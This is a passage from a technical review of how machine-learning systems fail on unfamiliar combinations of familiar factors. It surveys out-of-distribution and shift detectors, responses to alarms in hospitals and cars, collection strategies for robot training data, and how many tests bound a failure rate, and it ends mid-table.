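The simplest score is the model's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen answer. Confidence is low when an input lies near the boundary between two answers, but a new combination may lie far from any boundary. A model that relies on chest drains to identify a pneumothorax is just as confident when there is a drain but no pneumothorax. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a picture of a dog and a shark in the sea. A classifier trained on dogs but not on sharks gave its answer a probability of 52.9% because it used only the dog.

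Another kind of score measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data. PatchCore, a detector of factory defects, stores the features of small patches from normal images and compares each new patch with the nearest stored one. *EviRef* (2026) points out that such methods assume an anomaly changes how some part of the image looks. *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the counterexample of a bag of screws that has too few nuts, all of which look normal. On MVTec LOCO, a set of product photos, PatchCore has an AUC of 87.7% for local damage but 79.7% for missing, extra or wrongly combined parts.

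Distances based on the whole image could in principle detect a new pair. In the drain example, the two factors always agree in training, so an image where they disagree should stand out. But the network may not represent the pneumothorax at all, because the drain alone is enough to fit the training labels. Variation in other features can also hide the disagreement. The Mahalanobis distance, a common choice, rescales the features so that each direction has a variance of 1, then adds up the squared deviations. With 500 normally distributed directions, the sum for familiar images averages 500 with a standard deviation of about 32, so a new combination that adds 12 would go unnoticed.

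Developers can also train several models and flag inputs on which the models disagree. In the braking table, this would work if the models predicted different distances for old tyres on a wet road. But models trained on the same data may all learn the same shortcut and give the same wrong answer.

Combining scores helps when they miss different inputs. *Are All Outliers Alike?* (Kaur, Jha and colleagues, 2021) tested this on points in a plane, with two crescent-shaped classes and three groups of outliers. Confidence missed outliers far from all the data, while a comparison with the nearest neighbours' labels caught only those between the classes. With thresholds that accepted 95% of normal points, each of four scores caught between 15% and 81% of the outliers on its own, and together they caught 99.6%. All four could still miss a new combination if a shortcut gives it a normal value on every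 score.

### Tests on familiar parts in new combinations

Few experiments test detectors on new combinations of familiar factors. The usual benchmarks take their unfamiliar images from other datasets, such as house numbers for a classifier trained on animals and vehicles. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared many detectors on benchmarks of this kind. No type of detector was best in every case, and the ranking depended on the network and on how much the new images differed from the training images.

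Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, come closest to a direct test. They used an image generator to make objects with a part in an impossible position, such as a cup with its handle inside. They also regrouped ordinary photos so that the unfamiliar classes had similar parts to the familiar ones but in a different arrangement. The table shows the AUC of four detectors:

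| Detector | Images from other datasets | Similar parts, different arrangement | Part in an impossible position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (MCM) | 90.2% | 68.8% | 54.5% |
| Deviation from the main directions of the training features (ViM) | 61.9% | 55.6% | 76.3% |
| Ensemble of classifiers (COOK) | 90.8% | 56.3% | 58.3% |
| Comparison of parts (CoOD) | 96.2% | 75.4% | 94.2% |

CoOD uses a language model to list the visible parts of each class, then locates those parts in the image and compares their appearance and arrangement with training images. But with a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, it also accepts 46% of the impossible objects and 67% of the regrouped photos. The confidence score accepts 95.5% of the impossible objects, which is no better than chance.

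These results may not hold for X-rays or road scenes. Generated images can contain traces of the generator, which might make them easier to detect than real images of unusual combinations. An impossible position is also easier to notice than an unusual pairing of two ordinary things.

Dai and colleagues built a detector that records which sets of objects the model recognizes together in training images. Of the ordinary test images, 54.9% matched a recorded set, while 67.9% of the images in a set of nature photos produced an unrecorded combination of objects. But the objects in the nature photos were new, and the model produced unrecorded combinations because it gave each object the closest label it had. This is evidence that the method detects new factor values rather than new combinations.

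#### Wrong pairs in a factory

Factory inspection provides a clearer example of familiar values paired wrongly. The MVTec LOCO dataset includes images of bottles of cherry, orange and banana juice, each labelled with a picture of the matching fruit. A detector that learns the normal colours and the normal pictures separately would accept orange juice with a cherry on the label. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (Efe and Temizel, 2026) avoids this error by giving each kind of juice its own class.

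The best detectors for such defects work very well as long as nothing else changes. Efe and Temizel tested two of them, CSAD and SALAD, which had AUCs of 97.7% and 96.4%. When they darkened some test images and zoomed out on others, the AUCs fell to 68.1% and 62.3%. Many defect-free products now got higher anomaly scores than a typical defective product had under normal conditions. Efe and Temizel's own classifier, trained on normal images and artificial defects, still reached 92.5%, although its training images included neither change.

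Listing every correct pairing and rejecting the rest can work in a factory, but not in a hospital, where a patient may really have an unusual combination of conditions.

#### Correct recognition, wrong action

Sometimes a system recognizes every object correctly and still does the wrong thing. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* (Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) describes Teslas that responded to switched-off traffic lights on the back of a truck and braked for stop signs pictured on billboards. A monitor that checks the object detector finds no error, because the detector identified the traffic lights and stop signs correctly.

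Elhafsi and colleagues proposed a monitor that turns a car's camera image into a list of objects and their surroundings. Twice a second, a language model assesses whether anything on the list could mislead the car. In simulation, the monitor effectively recognized scenes that could, and it caught different anomalies than a conventional uncertainty-based detector. It was less useful for a robot arm controlled entirely by a learned model, because that model often failed for no reason obvious from the scene.

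### Detectors for batches of inputs

A change in the mix of patients may be impossible to detect from any single image but clear from a few hundred. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, tested this on 130,486 photographs of the retina. They trained a model to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes. The model detected 50% to 79% of the cases that needed referral, depending on the patient's ethnicity, so a change in the mix of patients could make it much less reliable.

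They compared three tests, each set to a false-alarm rate of 5%:

- *Classifier-based test*: train a network to tell images from the original validation data apart from images in use. If it does better than chance on held-out images, the two sets differ.
- *Deep kernel test*: train a network to measure how similar two images are, then compare the similarities within each set with those between the sets.
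- *Output test*: compare the distribution of each of the monitored model's outputs in the two sets. This requires no training on the new images.

Koch and colleagues simulated shifts by restricting the images in use to one group. The classifier-based test did best overall. The table shows how often it detected each shift after training on 1,000 images from each set:

| Images in use come only from | 50 test images | 100 test images | 500 test images |
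|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Photographs of merely adequate quality | 47% | 81% | 100% |
| A single ethnic group | 72% | 84% | 93% |
| Women | 4% | 8% | 4% |

The detection rate in the last row is about what false alarms alone would produce. With 30,000 training images, the test detected the shift to women in 79% of trials. A new factor value was far easier to detect. When the images in use had lower quality than any in the original data, 100 training images and about 50 test images from each set were enough to detect the change.

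All the groups in the table were already in the original data, so these shifts changed only how often familiar combinations occurred. Koch and colleagues did not test new combinations, but the drain example suggests which tests could detect them. If one feature measures the pneumothorax and another the drain, comparing the features one at a time does not detect the new combinations, because neither feature's distribution has changed. A linear classifier also fails to separate the new images from the training images. With weights a and b for the two factors, the training images score a + b or 0 and the new ones score a or b, so the AUC is 0.5 whatever the weights are. With enough images, a deeper network can learn to check whether the two factors are both present or both absent.

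### Which kind of shift has occurred?

A detector is more useful if it indicates what has changed. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that common detectors separate familiar from unfamiliar images well but give very similar scores to different kinds of unfamiliar images.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, developed a procedure that distinguishes a change in how common the disease is (*prevalence shift*) from a change in the images (*covariate shift*), such as a different mix of scanners:

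1. Compare the new batch with reference images, using both the model's outputs and the features of a general image encoder. Continue if either differs.
2. Estimate from the model's outputs how common the disease is in the new batch.
3. Resample the reference images so that the disease is equally common in them, and repeat the comparison.
4. If the features no longer differ, the cause is prevalence. If they still differ, the images have changed. In that case, prevalence has changed as well if the resampling removed a difference in the outputs.

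The procedure uses both model outputs and encoder features because each misses shifts that the other detects. On chest X-rays, the outputs revealed fewer than 5% of the changes in the share of women, while good encoder features revealed most of them. The outputs worked better for changes in prevalence. With batches of 500 images, the procedure correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts on average, and with 1,000 images it identified 85% of mixed shifts.

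If the disease has become more common, adjusting the model's output probabilities may be enough. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that the same adjustment can make the model much worse if the mix of scanners has changed instead.

The procedure has no separate category for a new combination. In the drain example, the disease is as common as before but the images differ, so the procedure could at best classify the change as "covariate shift". A hospital might then try to correct for differences between scanners, which would not address the drains.

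### Detecting a loss of accuracy

Even a large shift may do no harm. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested a model that looks for tumours in tissue images. They used images from three hospitals as a reference and compared them with images from two others, each with a different scanner. For each new hospital, they drew 20 batches of 5,000 images, half of them with a tumour:

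| | Hospital with Hamamatsu scanner | Hospital with Philips scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in the images, relative to normal variation (Mahalanobis distance) | about 130 times | about 270 times |
| Change in AUC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in confidence index | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

The hospital with the larger shift by this measure had slightly better results than the reference hospitals, while the other had much worse results. Anyone who relied on the size of the shift would have investigated the wrong hospital first.

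The confidence index in the last row is the average of 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the model's estimated probability of a tumour. It is 0 if p is always 0.5 and 1 if p is always 0 or 1. Calculating it doesn't require the true diagnoses, and here it moved in the same direction as accuracy.

The 40 batches are weaker evidence than their number might suggest, because they come from only two hospitals. Both scanners were also new factor values, rather than familiar values in a new combination. On a new combination, a model that relies on a shortcut can be wrong but still confident, like the earlier classifier that labelled a malignant patch as normal. In the drain example, accuracy can fall from 100% to zero without any change in the confidence index or the share of positive answers. To rule out such a failure, a hospital needs correct diagnoses for at least a sample of recent images, including some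 from each combination it suspects of causing errors.

### Attributing a loss to its causes

Once a hospital knows that a model's accuracy has fallen, it has to find out why. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) studies models that outline multiple sclerosis lesions in the brain. A model's score can fall at a new hospital because the scanner differs or because the experts there draw the reference outlines differently.

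Their method uses *Shapley values*, which divide a total among several causes by averaging over every order in which the causes could have been added. Let L(S) be the loss of performance if only the scanner changes, L(A) the loss if only the annotators change, and L(S, A) the loss if both do. The scanner's share is

φ(S) = ½ [ L(S) + L(S, A) − L(A) ]

For example, suppose the scanner alone lowers performance by 2 points, the annotators alone lower it by 4, and both together lower it by 12. The scanner's share of the combined drop is ½(2 + 12 − 4) = 5 points, and the annotators' share is 7.

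The shares always add up to the total, but they hide interactions. In this example, 6 of the 12 points arise only when both things change, and the method splits them equally between the two causes. If neither change did any harm alone but the two together caused a 12-point loss, each would still get 6. The hospital might then replace its scanner without learning that the problem was the combination, so it should also look at L(S) and L(A).

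Usually, nobody has data in which only one of the two has changed. Gordaliza and colleagues estimate the missing results by giving more weight to training examples that resemble the new conditions. Like any reweighting, this doesn't work for a combination with no training examples.

The test of the method used scans from 53 patients at four centres, with outlines by seven experts. In a comparison meant to change only the annotator, annotation accounted for an average loss of 7.4% in the Dice score, a measure of overlap, and image acquisition for 1.6%. For a model tested at a new centre, acquisition accounted for 6.5% and annotation for 2.6%. The expected cause accounted for more of the loss both times, but the standard deviations were larger than the averages. The method also requires someone to specify the possible causes in advance.

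### What can a system do after an alarm?

A diagnostic model can abstain and leave the image to a radiologist. Suppose a department takes 200 familiar X-rays a day and its detector flags 5% of them by mistake. A radiologist then has to read ten images because of false alarms, which takes 10 to 20 minutes at one or two minutes each. If the model also sorts the reading queue, the hospital has to decide where flagged images go. Putting them at the end could delay treatment for a patient with an unrecognized pneumothorax.

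If new combinations are rare, most of a detector's alarms can be false. Suppose one image in 1,000 has a new combination, and the detector flags 80% of these images but also 5% of the others. Among 100,000 images, it would raise 80 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. Radiologists who see so many false alarms may stop paying attention to the detector.

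Batch tests produce fewer alarms, but each one takes more work. A weekly test with a false-alarm rate of 5% gives two or three false alarms a year at each hospital. Koch and colleagues suggest that after an alarm, the manufacturer should look for the cause, such as new equipment or different patients, and assess whether the model still works well enough. Not every shift requires a correction. (Manufacturers also have legal duties to monitor their products, which a later section covers.)

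A moving car has fewer safe options because it must act while the alarm is being checked. At 30 images per second, a false-alarm rate of 5% means an average of 1.5 false alarms per second. The car could wait for several alarms in a row before reacting, but at 45 mph it covers 20 metres per second. A similar precaution delayed Uber's test car in Tempe by a second just before the crash. Detectors also take time to run. On the same computer, a confidence score handled 89 images per second, while Liu and colleagues' full method handled 1.5. At that slower rate, a car at 45 mph would travel about 13 metres between checks.

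Stopping can be dangerous too. In Elhafsi and colleagues' simulations, misleading signs and traffic lights made the car stop in places such as the middle of an intersection or a freeway. A monitor that responded to every alarm with an emergency stop could create the same danger. Slowing down is often safer because it shortens the stopping distance and gives the system more time to recognize what is ahead. In the NIST road test, the detectors recognized the partly hidden stop sign in time at 10 mph but not at 25 mph. But a car that slows suddenly on a fast road may be hit from behind. Handing over to a human driver works only if the driver is paying attention, and the operator in Tempe was not.

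*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) describes FORTRESS, a system that plans how a robot retreats to safety. Large pretrained models identify safe places to go and areas to avoid. These models are too slow to steer the robot from moment to moment, so a conventional planner works out the path after an alarm.

A safety check can also prevent a collision when the system fails to detect that a combination is new. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, describes a method by Musau and colleagues that calculates which states a vehicle could reach in the next few moments. If any of them is unsafe, a separate safety controller takes over from the learned one. The method still requires the system to know where the obstacles are.

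## What reduces the failures?

An alarm or a safety controller can limit the harm from an unfamiliar combination, but the model remains just as weak on it. The most direct remedy is to collect training examples of that combination. Developers can't cover every combination, so they have to choose which ones to collect. The best evidence on how to choose comes from robotics, where researchers can set up any combination they like.

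### Choosing which combinations to collect

Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, compared several collection patterns for robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. With two factors of four values each, the main patterns are:

| Pattern | Combinations collected | Cells filled, out of 16 | Would an additive rule determine the rest? |
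|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | Both factors take a new value each time | 4 | No |
| L | One full row and one full column | 7 | Yes |
| Stair | The two factors take turns changing | 7 | Yes |
| Complete | All | 16 | Nothing is left |

Effort here means how often someone has to change a factor, for example by swapping an object or raising the table. In simulation, with ten values per factor and 100 demonstrations, the first three patterns came close to Complete after 20 changes instead of 100. When five factors varied at once, only Stair clearly beat a random choice of combinations.

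Diagonal did surprisingly well, given that diagonal data don't determine the other cells. A likely reason is that most factors in the simulation, such as the table's texture, changed how the scene looked but not what the robot had to do.

The real robot had to put a fork into a container. Five factors with four values each gave 1,024 combinations, and the L pattern covered 16 of them with ten demonstrations each. The robot then succeeded in 59 of 90 tests on unseen pairs of values. It succeeded in 28 without pretraining on an older collection of robot demonstrations, and in 22 with pretraining but no variation in the new demonstrations. It succeeded in 8 of 9 tests on unseen pairs of fork type and table height, but in only 2 of 9 on unseen pairs of fork position and table height, perhaps because position and height both change how the robot has to reach.

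#### Covering the pairs that interact

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, used a simulated task in which every factor affects the robot's actions. The robot has to put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, so there are 64 tasks. All training sets in the following comparison included every object, container and button:

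| Tasks in training | Prediction error, familiar tasks | Prediction error, unseen tasks | Success on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0065 | 0.0342 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 0.0066 | 0.0155 | 23.9% |
| 16 | 0.0067 | 0.0076 | 82.3% |

The error on familiar tasks hardly changed, so it gave no hint of which robot would fail.

If the three factors had additive effects, ten of the 64 tasks (1 + 3 + 3 + 3) would be enough to determine the rest. But when a robot trained on ten tasks, its success on an unseen task depended on how many of that task's three pairs of factor values had occurred in training. Wang and colleagues therefore chose 16 tasks that contain each of the 48 possible pairs exactly once. A robot trained on these 16 tasks succeeded in 78.2% of unseen tasks, while a robot trained on all 64 with the same total number of demonstrations succeeded in 78.6% overall. With smaller totals, the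 16-task plan did better because it left more demonstrations for each task.

In a second task, the robot has to put two objects into different containers. The instruction names only the second container, so the right first step depends on a later part of the instruction. Wang and colleagues kept the number of training tasks at 12 but reduced the number of different pairs of first object and second container in them from 12 to 4. Success on unseen tasks fell, and the robot put both objects into the same container more often. When data can't be collected for every pair, pairs whose factors interact should come first.

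#### Finding the neglected factor

A model may also rely on one factor and neglect another. In *Scale Up Strategically*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning robot models on data in which each colour always went with one type of object. They then asked for a blue cup when the scene contained only a blue star and a red cup. When one model, π₀.₅, chose either object, it chose the one that matched the requested colour about 79% of the time. Across six models, colour was usually the strongest factor, and the models often neglected size and the verb in the instruction.

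Their collection pattern, called V, adds a column to Stair that pairs one value of the neglected factor with every value of the stronger one. If the data include a robot lifting objects of every colour, colour no longer predicts the verb so well. On a real robot that had to pick up buns, V succeeded 54.2% of the time with 100 demonstrations. Random choice reached 47.9% and L 37.5%, even with 200 demonstrations. Part of V's lead may come from covering more of the grid, because the tests included combinations from the training data. In one simulated setting, where the factors were verb and size, V did worse than random choice, 51% to 68%.

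Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, estimate which factor would benefit most from new data. They leave out the demonstrations that vary one factor, add them back in steps, train a model at each step, and fit the curve

success = 1 − a(n + n₀)ᵇ, with a > 0 and b < 0

where n is the number of demonstrations that vary this factor and n₀ the number of all others. They then spend the budget on the factors whose curves promise the largest gain. With 100 extra demonstrations, average success in simulation was 66.9%, against 55.4% for an equal split and 58.5% when the whole budget went to the factor with the lowest success rate. But each new demonstration varied only one factor, and the tests used new factor values, so these results say little about recombination.

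Training on more combinations of factors doesn't always help. Adding rural nights and urban days to the training data barely improved Mallak and Maalouf's driving model on urban nights. Hospitals also have less control over their data than robotics laboratories because they can't assign diseases to patients, but they can choose which existing images to label and which other hospitals to ask for data.

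### Filling cells with generated images

If real examples are unavailable, a generator can make artificial ones. But a generator trained on the same data may have learned the same correlations. If it is prompted for an image of a chest drain without a pneumothorax, it may draw the pneumothorax anyway. The image would then be labelled "no pneumothorax", and a classifier trained on it would learn from a wrong label.

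*Compositional Generative Modeling from Decentralized Data* (Morshed and Boddeti, 2026) demonstrates the problem using four clusters of points: top left, top right, bottom left and bottom right. The training data lacked the top right cluster, and three standard methods failed to generate it properly.

Their own method penalizes the generator when the effect of a combination differs from the sum of the effects of its factors. At each step, a generator of this kind moves a noisy image x in some direction v. For a combination y with values y₁, …, yₖ, the penalty pushes the model toward

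v(x, y) = v(x) + Σ [ v(x, yᵢ) − v(x) ]

where v(x) is the direction when nobody has specified any factor. With this penalty, the generator also produced the missing cluster.

One method is meant for institutions that can't share their data, such as hospitals. Each institution trains a generator on its own images, and the method combines only the generators. Morshed and Boddeti split ChestX-ray14 into four parts and generated X-rays for 54 combinations of diseases. A classifier trained only on these images recognized the combinations in real X-rays better than classifiers trained on the output of other generators.

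Each of the 54 combinations made up at least 0.1% of the data, or about 110 images, so none was missing, though some were rare. In a robot-planning test, some combinations were missing from the training data, which showed a robot arm moving a cube between neighbouring quarters of a surface but never diagonally. The two versions of the method succeeded in 53% to 56% of diagonal moves, compared with at most 40% for the other methods.

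The penalty replaces the learned correlation with an assumption that the factors don't interact, although some diseases do interact. On an X-ray of a standing patient, fluid around the lung usually has a curved upper edge, but the edge is straight if there is air in the same space. A generator trained without images of fluid and air together could draw the wrong edge, and there would be no real image of the combination to compare it with. RadEdit's masks make it less dependent on such an assumption, but it can edit only what someone has outlined.

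### Separating the factors inside the model

Another approach changes the model so that it handles each factor separately. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* compares architectures by training more than 5,000 models on six image collections with known factors. Each training run withholds a whole region of the table. Every test combination shares some number of factor values with the training combination most like it, and the difficulty depends on the smallest such number, called c. If the factors are size, colour and shape and c is 2, every test object matches some training object in two factors, as a small blue cube matches a small blue sphere in size and colour. If c is 1, some test objects match no training object in more than one factor.

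Nearly all models were perfect on familiar combinations, and none could handle new values. Between these extremes, accuracy generally fell as c decreased. Models pretrained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, usually did worse than models trained from scratch.

The best design used a separate network for each factor, but this added 300% to 600% to the number of parameters. *Attribute Invariant Networks* separate much less:

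1. Each factor has its own first layer. Errors on other factors never adjust this layer.
2. The features of each factor pass separately through the same shared layers.
3. Each factor has its own final classifier.

This adds only 6.4% to 16% to the parameters of an ordinary network, and accuracy on unseen combinations rose by an average of 23.43 percentage points. The results for four of the collections show how much the gain varied:

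| Image collection | Ordinary network | Attribute Invariant Network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-RAVEN (visual puzzles) | 11.3% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| CLEVR (computer-drawn objects) | 24.7% | 54.3% | 54.0% |
| MPI3D (objects held by a robot arm) | 41.6% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| Cars3D (car models from different angles) | 33.9% | 43.9% | 46.7% |

The network needs a label for every relevant factor of every training image. None of the collections contains X-rays or road scenes. The design also can't guarantee that a factor's layer is unaffected by the other factors. In an X-ray model, the layer for pneumothorax would still receive information about the drain, and could use it if pneumothorax and drains nearly always occurred together.

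Separation can also remove information that a model needs. Wang and colleagues gave a robot only the part of the instruction that applied to its current step. The robot did well on unseen tasks with objects, containers and buttons, even after training on only a few tasks. But it couldn't learn to keep two objects in different containers, because the first step depended on an instruction the robot hadn't yet received.

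#### Aligning the features

Wang, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Compositional Generalization via Compositional Feature Alignment*, start from a pretrained encoder and try to make its features for class and domain perpendicular. A domain is a style or setting, such as sketches or a particular wildlife camera. The method has two stages:

1. Keep the encoder fixed and train two linear classifiers, one for the class and one for the domain, while pushing their directions to be perpendicular.
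2. Keep the classifiers fixed and fine-tune the encoder, so that its features line up with those directions.

They tested this on four image collections with some pairs of class and domain missing from training. These are the results for CLIP:

| Collection | Fine-tuning, familiar pairs | Fine-tuning, unseen pairs | Reweighting, unseen pairs | Feature alignment, unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
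| Office-Home (everyday objects) | 94.3% | 51.0% | 52.2% | 54.3% |
| DomainNet (objects in six styles) | 82.0% | 7.5% | 7.6% | 7.3% |
| iWildCam (wild animals) | 74.5% | 16.5% | 17.4% | 18.3% |
| FMoW (satellite images, worst region) | 65.8% | 38.7% | 41.1% | 41.6% |

The gains are small compared with the remaining gap, though not all of that gap arises because the pairs are new. The pairs withheld in the DomainNet test were chosen because CLIP did worst on them before fine-tuning.

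Averaging the weights of the original and the aligned model raised accuracy on unseen Office-Home pairs to 56.9% but lowered it on FMoW. The method needs a class label for every image but far fewer domain labels. With 10% of the domain labels, accuracy on the unseen Office-Home pairs was still 53.4%. Compositional risk minimization had larger gains in its own tests, mostly on simpler tables, but it requires labels for all factors.

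### Repairing pathology models

Two methods from 2026 fine-tune pathology foundation models so that stains and scanners affect their embeddings less. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance*, published in November, uses PLISM, a collection of 46 types of human tissue. PLISM covers every combination of 13 stains and seven scanners, which is possible because any scanner can scan any slide.

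During training, the model receives a patch of tissue and has to find the same place among 900 patches with a different stain or scanner. All 900 share one stain and one scanner, so the model can identify the right patch only by its tissue. The training needs no diagnostic labels and adjusts only added weights, which amount to less than 5% of the model's size.

PathoROB's robustness index rose for all seven models, from 0.47 to 0.84 for Phikon-v2 and from 0.86 to 0.91 for Virchow2. These gains are somewhat overstated, because the same index determined which version of each model was kept. On 38 separate slide-classification tasks, the average AUC rose by between 0.009 and 0.038.

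On one set of TCGA images, however, classification scores fell in 20 of 21 comparisons, by an average of five points in those 20. For four models, the predicted probabilities became less reliable. The TCGA scores may have fallen because the models stopped using the hospital as a shortcut that works on that test, or because the fine-tuning removed useful information about the tissue. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

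*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning*, from July, reports that the average robustness index of ten models rose from 0.72 to 0.87 after fine-tuning. Its headline 43% improvement in performance is based on the models' rankings. The scores changed much less, for example from 54.9 to 56.6 on a set of 63 slide-level tasks. Two models got slightly worse on one benchmark each. The paper doesn't disclose the training method, so other laboratories can't repeat the work.

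A change of scanner looks like a simple shift in the final embedding, but the fine-tuned model learned to ignore the scanner much earlier in the network. One model could match tissue across scanners about eight layers earlier than it could before fine-tuning. This may explain why corrections to finished embeddings, such as ComBat, can work less well than hoped.

Neither study measures diagnostic accuracy in use. Their robustness tests use hospitals, scanners or stains that were absent from the fine-tuning data, which are new factor values rather than new combinations of familiar ones. Repeating Carretero and colleagues' experiment with the repaired models would show whether they cope better with missing combinations. There is reason to expect that they would, because a classifier has less opportunity to use the hospital as a shortcut when the embedding contains less information about it.

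### Restricting use

A developer can also avoid using a system on combinations it handles poorly. Gao and colleagues' robot could handle different forks at any table height, but only familiar pairs of fork position and table height. Limiting the robot to the 16 combinations in its demonstrations would be more cautious than restricting only those pairs, but would exclude 98% of the 1,024 possible combinations.

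Banning a car from driving in one combination of conditions removes much less driving time than banning it from a single condition altogether. In the driving data with 36 cells, a ban on night driving would remove 9% of driving time and a ban on snow and ice 5%. A ban on rural roads at night in snow or ice would remove a small fraction of 1%. But the car must recognize the forbidden combination in time and have a safe place to stop. One icy stretch can also rule out an entire journey.

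In a hospital, excluding only X-rays that show a drain but no pneumothorax would require already knowing the diagnosis that the model is supposed to make. Excluding every X-ray with a drain would remove 27% of the Munich images. The remaining images would still include patients with an untreated pneumothorax, whom a model that relies on drains is most likely to miss.

A restriction also covers only the factors that someone thought to list. The crash in Tempe happened within the conditions that Uber had approved.

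### Empty cells and rare cells

The remedies differ most in what they can do when there are no examples at all:

| Remedy | Empty cell | Rare cell |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting the combination itself | Helps, if it is possible to collect | Helps |
| Collecting related combinations | Helps if they cover the interactions that matter | Helps |
| Reweighting | Nothing to reweight in that cell | Can help |
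| Generated images | Help if the assumption about how factors combine is right | Can help, and real images allow a check |
| Separating or aligning features | Can help, given labels and enough coverage | Can help |
| Fine-tuning against stains and scanners | Plausible but untested | Plausible but untested |
| Restricting use | Avoids the failure if the system can recognize the combination | Same |

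Reweighting the other cells had little effect on the missing pairs of class and domain, adding between 0.1 and 2.4 points.

A few examples can help a lot if the model already has the necessary skills. Wang and colleagues first trained a robot on four tasks that together included every object, container and button. It succeeded 0.4% of the time on the other 60 tasks. After fine-tuning with one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, it succeeded 54.7% of the time. A robot trained from scratch with the same total number of demonstrations did much worse. Apparently, the first robot could already handle the objects, containers and buttons, and mainly had to learn which part of the instruction controlled which action.

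The classifier trained on CANDID-PTX, by contrast, failed on X-rays showing a drain but no pneumothorax, even though its training data included a few. One difference is that the robot's fine-tuning data gave every combination equal weight, while in the classifier's data, images on which the shortcut worked outnumbered these rare X-rays. A hospital that obtains a few such X-rays should therefore also give them more weight in training.

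## How much testing would be enough, and what do the rules require?

After retraining a model on a weak combination, a developer has to check that it now fails rarely enough. Even if it passes all n tests on that combination, its true failure rate may be above zero, since a model that fails once in 1,000 tests on average will usually pass the first 100.

If the failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

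(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the *rule of three*. To bound the failure rate at 1%, a developer needs about 300 tests without a failure.

The driving study by Mallak and Maalouf has 96 combinations, so bounding the failure rate of each at 1% takes 96 × 300 = 28,800 test drives. Their drives last just under seven seconds, so this is about 53 hours of simulated driving. That much simulation is easy to run, but a car that fails in 1% of seven-second drives fails about five times an hour. Lowering the limit to one failure per million drives for each combination would take 288 million drives, or about 61 years of continuous driving. Ten more yes-or-no factors would multiply either number of drives by 1,024.

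Even 28,800 tests are too few for some purposes. The 95% confidence level applies to each combination separately, so if the true failure rate were 1% everywhere, about five of the 96 combinations would pass by luck. To be 95% confident about all of them at once, a developer needs about 750 tests of each, or 72,000 in total. Good models can also fail by bad luck. A model with a failure rate of 0.01%, a hundred times lower than required, has only a 6% chance of passing all 28,800 tests. A practical plan would therefore allow some failures. Allowing one per combination raises the number of tests needed for each from 300 to about 475.

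The tests also have to be independent and typical of the combination. Replaying the same drive 300 times in a simulator counts as one test, and 300 snowy drives on one street reveal little about performance on other streets.

### Getting by with fewer tests

The 12-condition plan described earlier covers every pair of factor values in the driving study. At 300 tests per condition, it takes 3,600 tests, compared with 28,800 for testing every condition. Those 3,600 tests are enough to bound the failure rate at 1% in all 96 conditions if failures come from pairs of values, regardless of the other factors, and no condition contains more than one faulty pair.

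If the first assumption is false, the plan can miss a serious failure. A model could pass all 3,600 tests and still fail half the time on snowy urban nights, which make up eight of the 96 conditions and which the plan leaves out.

The second assumption also matters because each condition contains ten pairs. If every pair could cause failures at a rate of up to 1%, an untested condition could fail nearly 10% of the time. Bounding each pair's rate at 0.1% would solve this, but it would take 36,000 tests, more than testing all 96 conditions directly.

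Risk weighting also reduces the number of tests, by testing common conditions more strictly than rare ones. Suppose ten conditions make up 95% of driving. Showing that the failure rate is at most 1% in each of these and at most 10% in each of the other 86 takes about 5,600 tests, and the overall failure rate is then at most 1.45%. But if a hard winter or a move to a new city raises the share of the rare conditions from 5% to 20%, the bound rises to 2.8%. The weights should also reflect how much harm a failure does, because crashes may be deadliest in a rare condition.

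### Passing every subgroup and failing a combination

Results for each factor value can hide a weak combination just as an overall average can. Suppose a hospital requires a model to find at least 90% of cases of a disease overall, in each age group and on each scanner. The model has the following results for 10,000 patients with the disease:

| | Scanner A | Scanner B | Both scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
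| Under 70 | 4,320 of 4,500 (96%) | 864 of 900 (96%) | 5,184 of 5,400 (96%) |
| 70 and over | 4,320 of 4,500 (96%) | **40 of 100 (40%)** | 4,360 of 4,600 (94.8%) |
| All ages | 8,640 of 9,000 (96%) | 904 of 1,000 (90.4%) | 9,544 of 10,000 (95.4%) |

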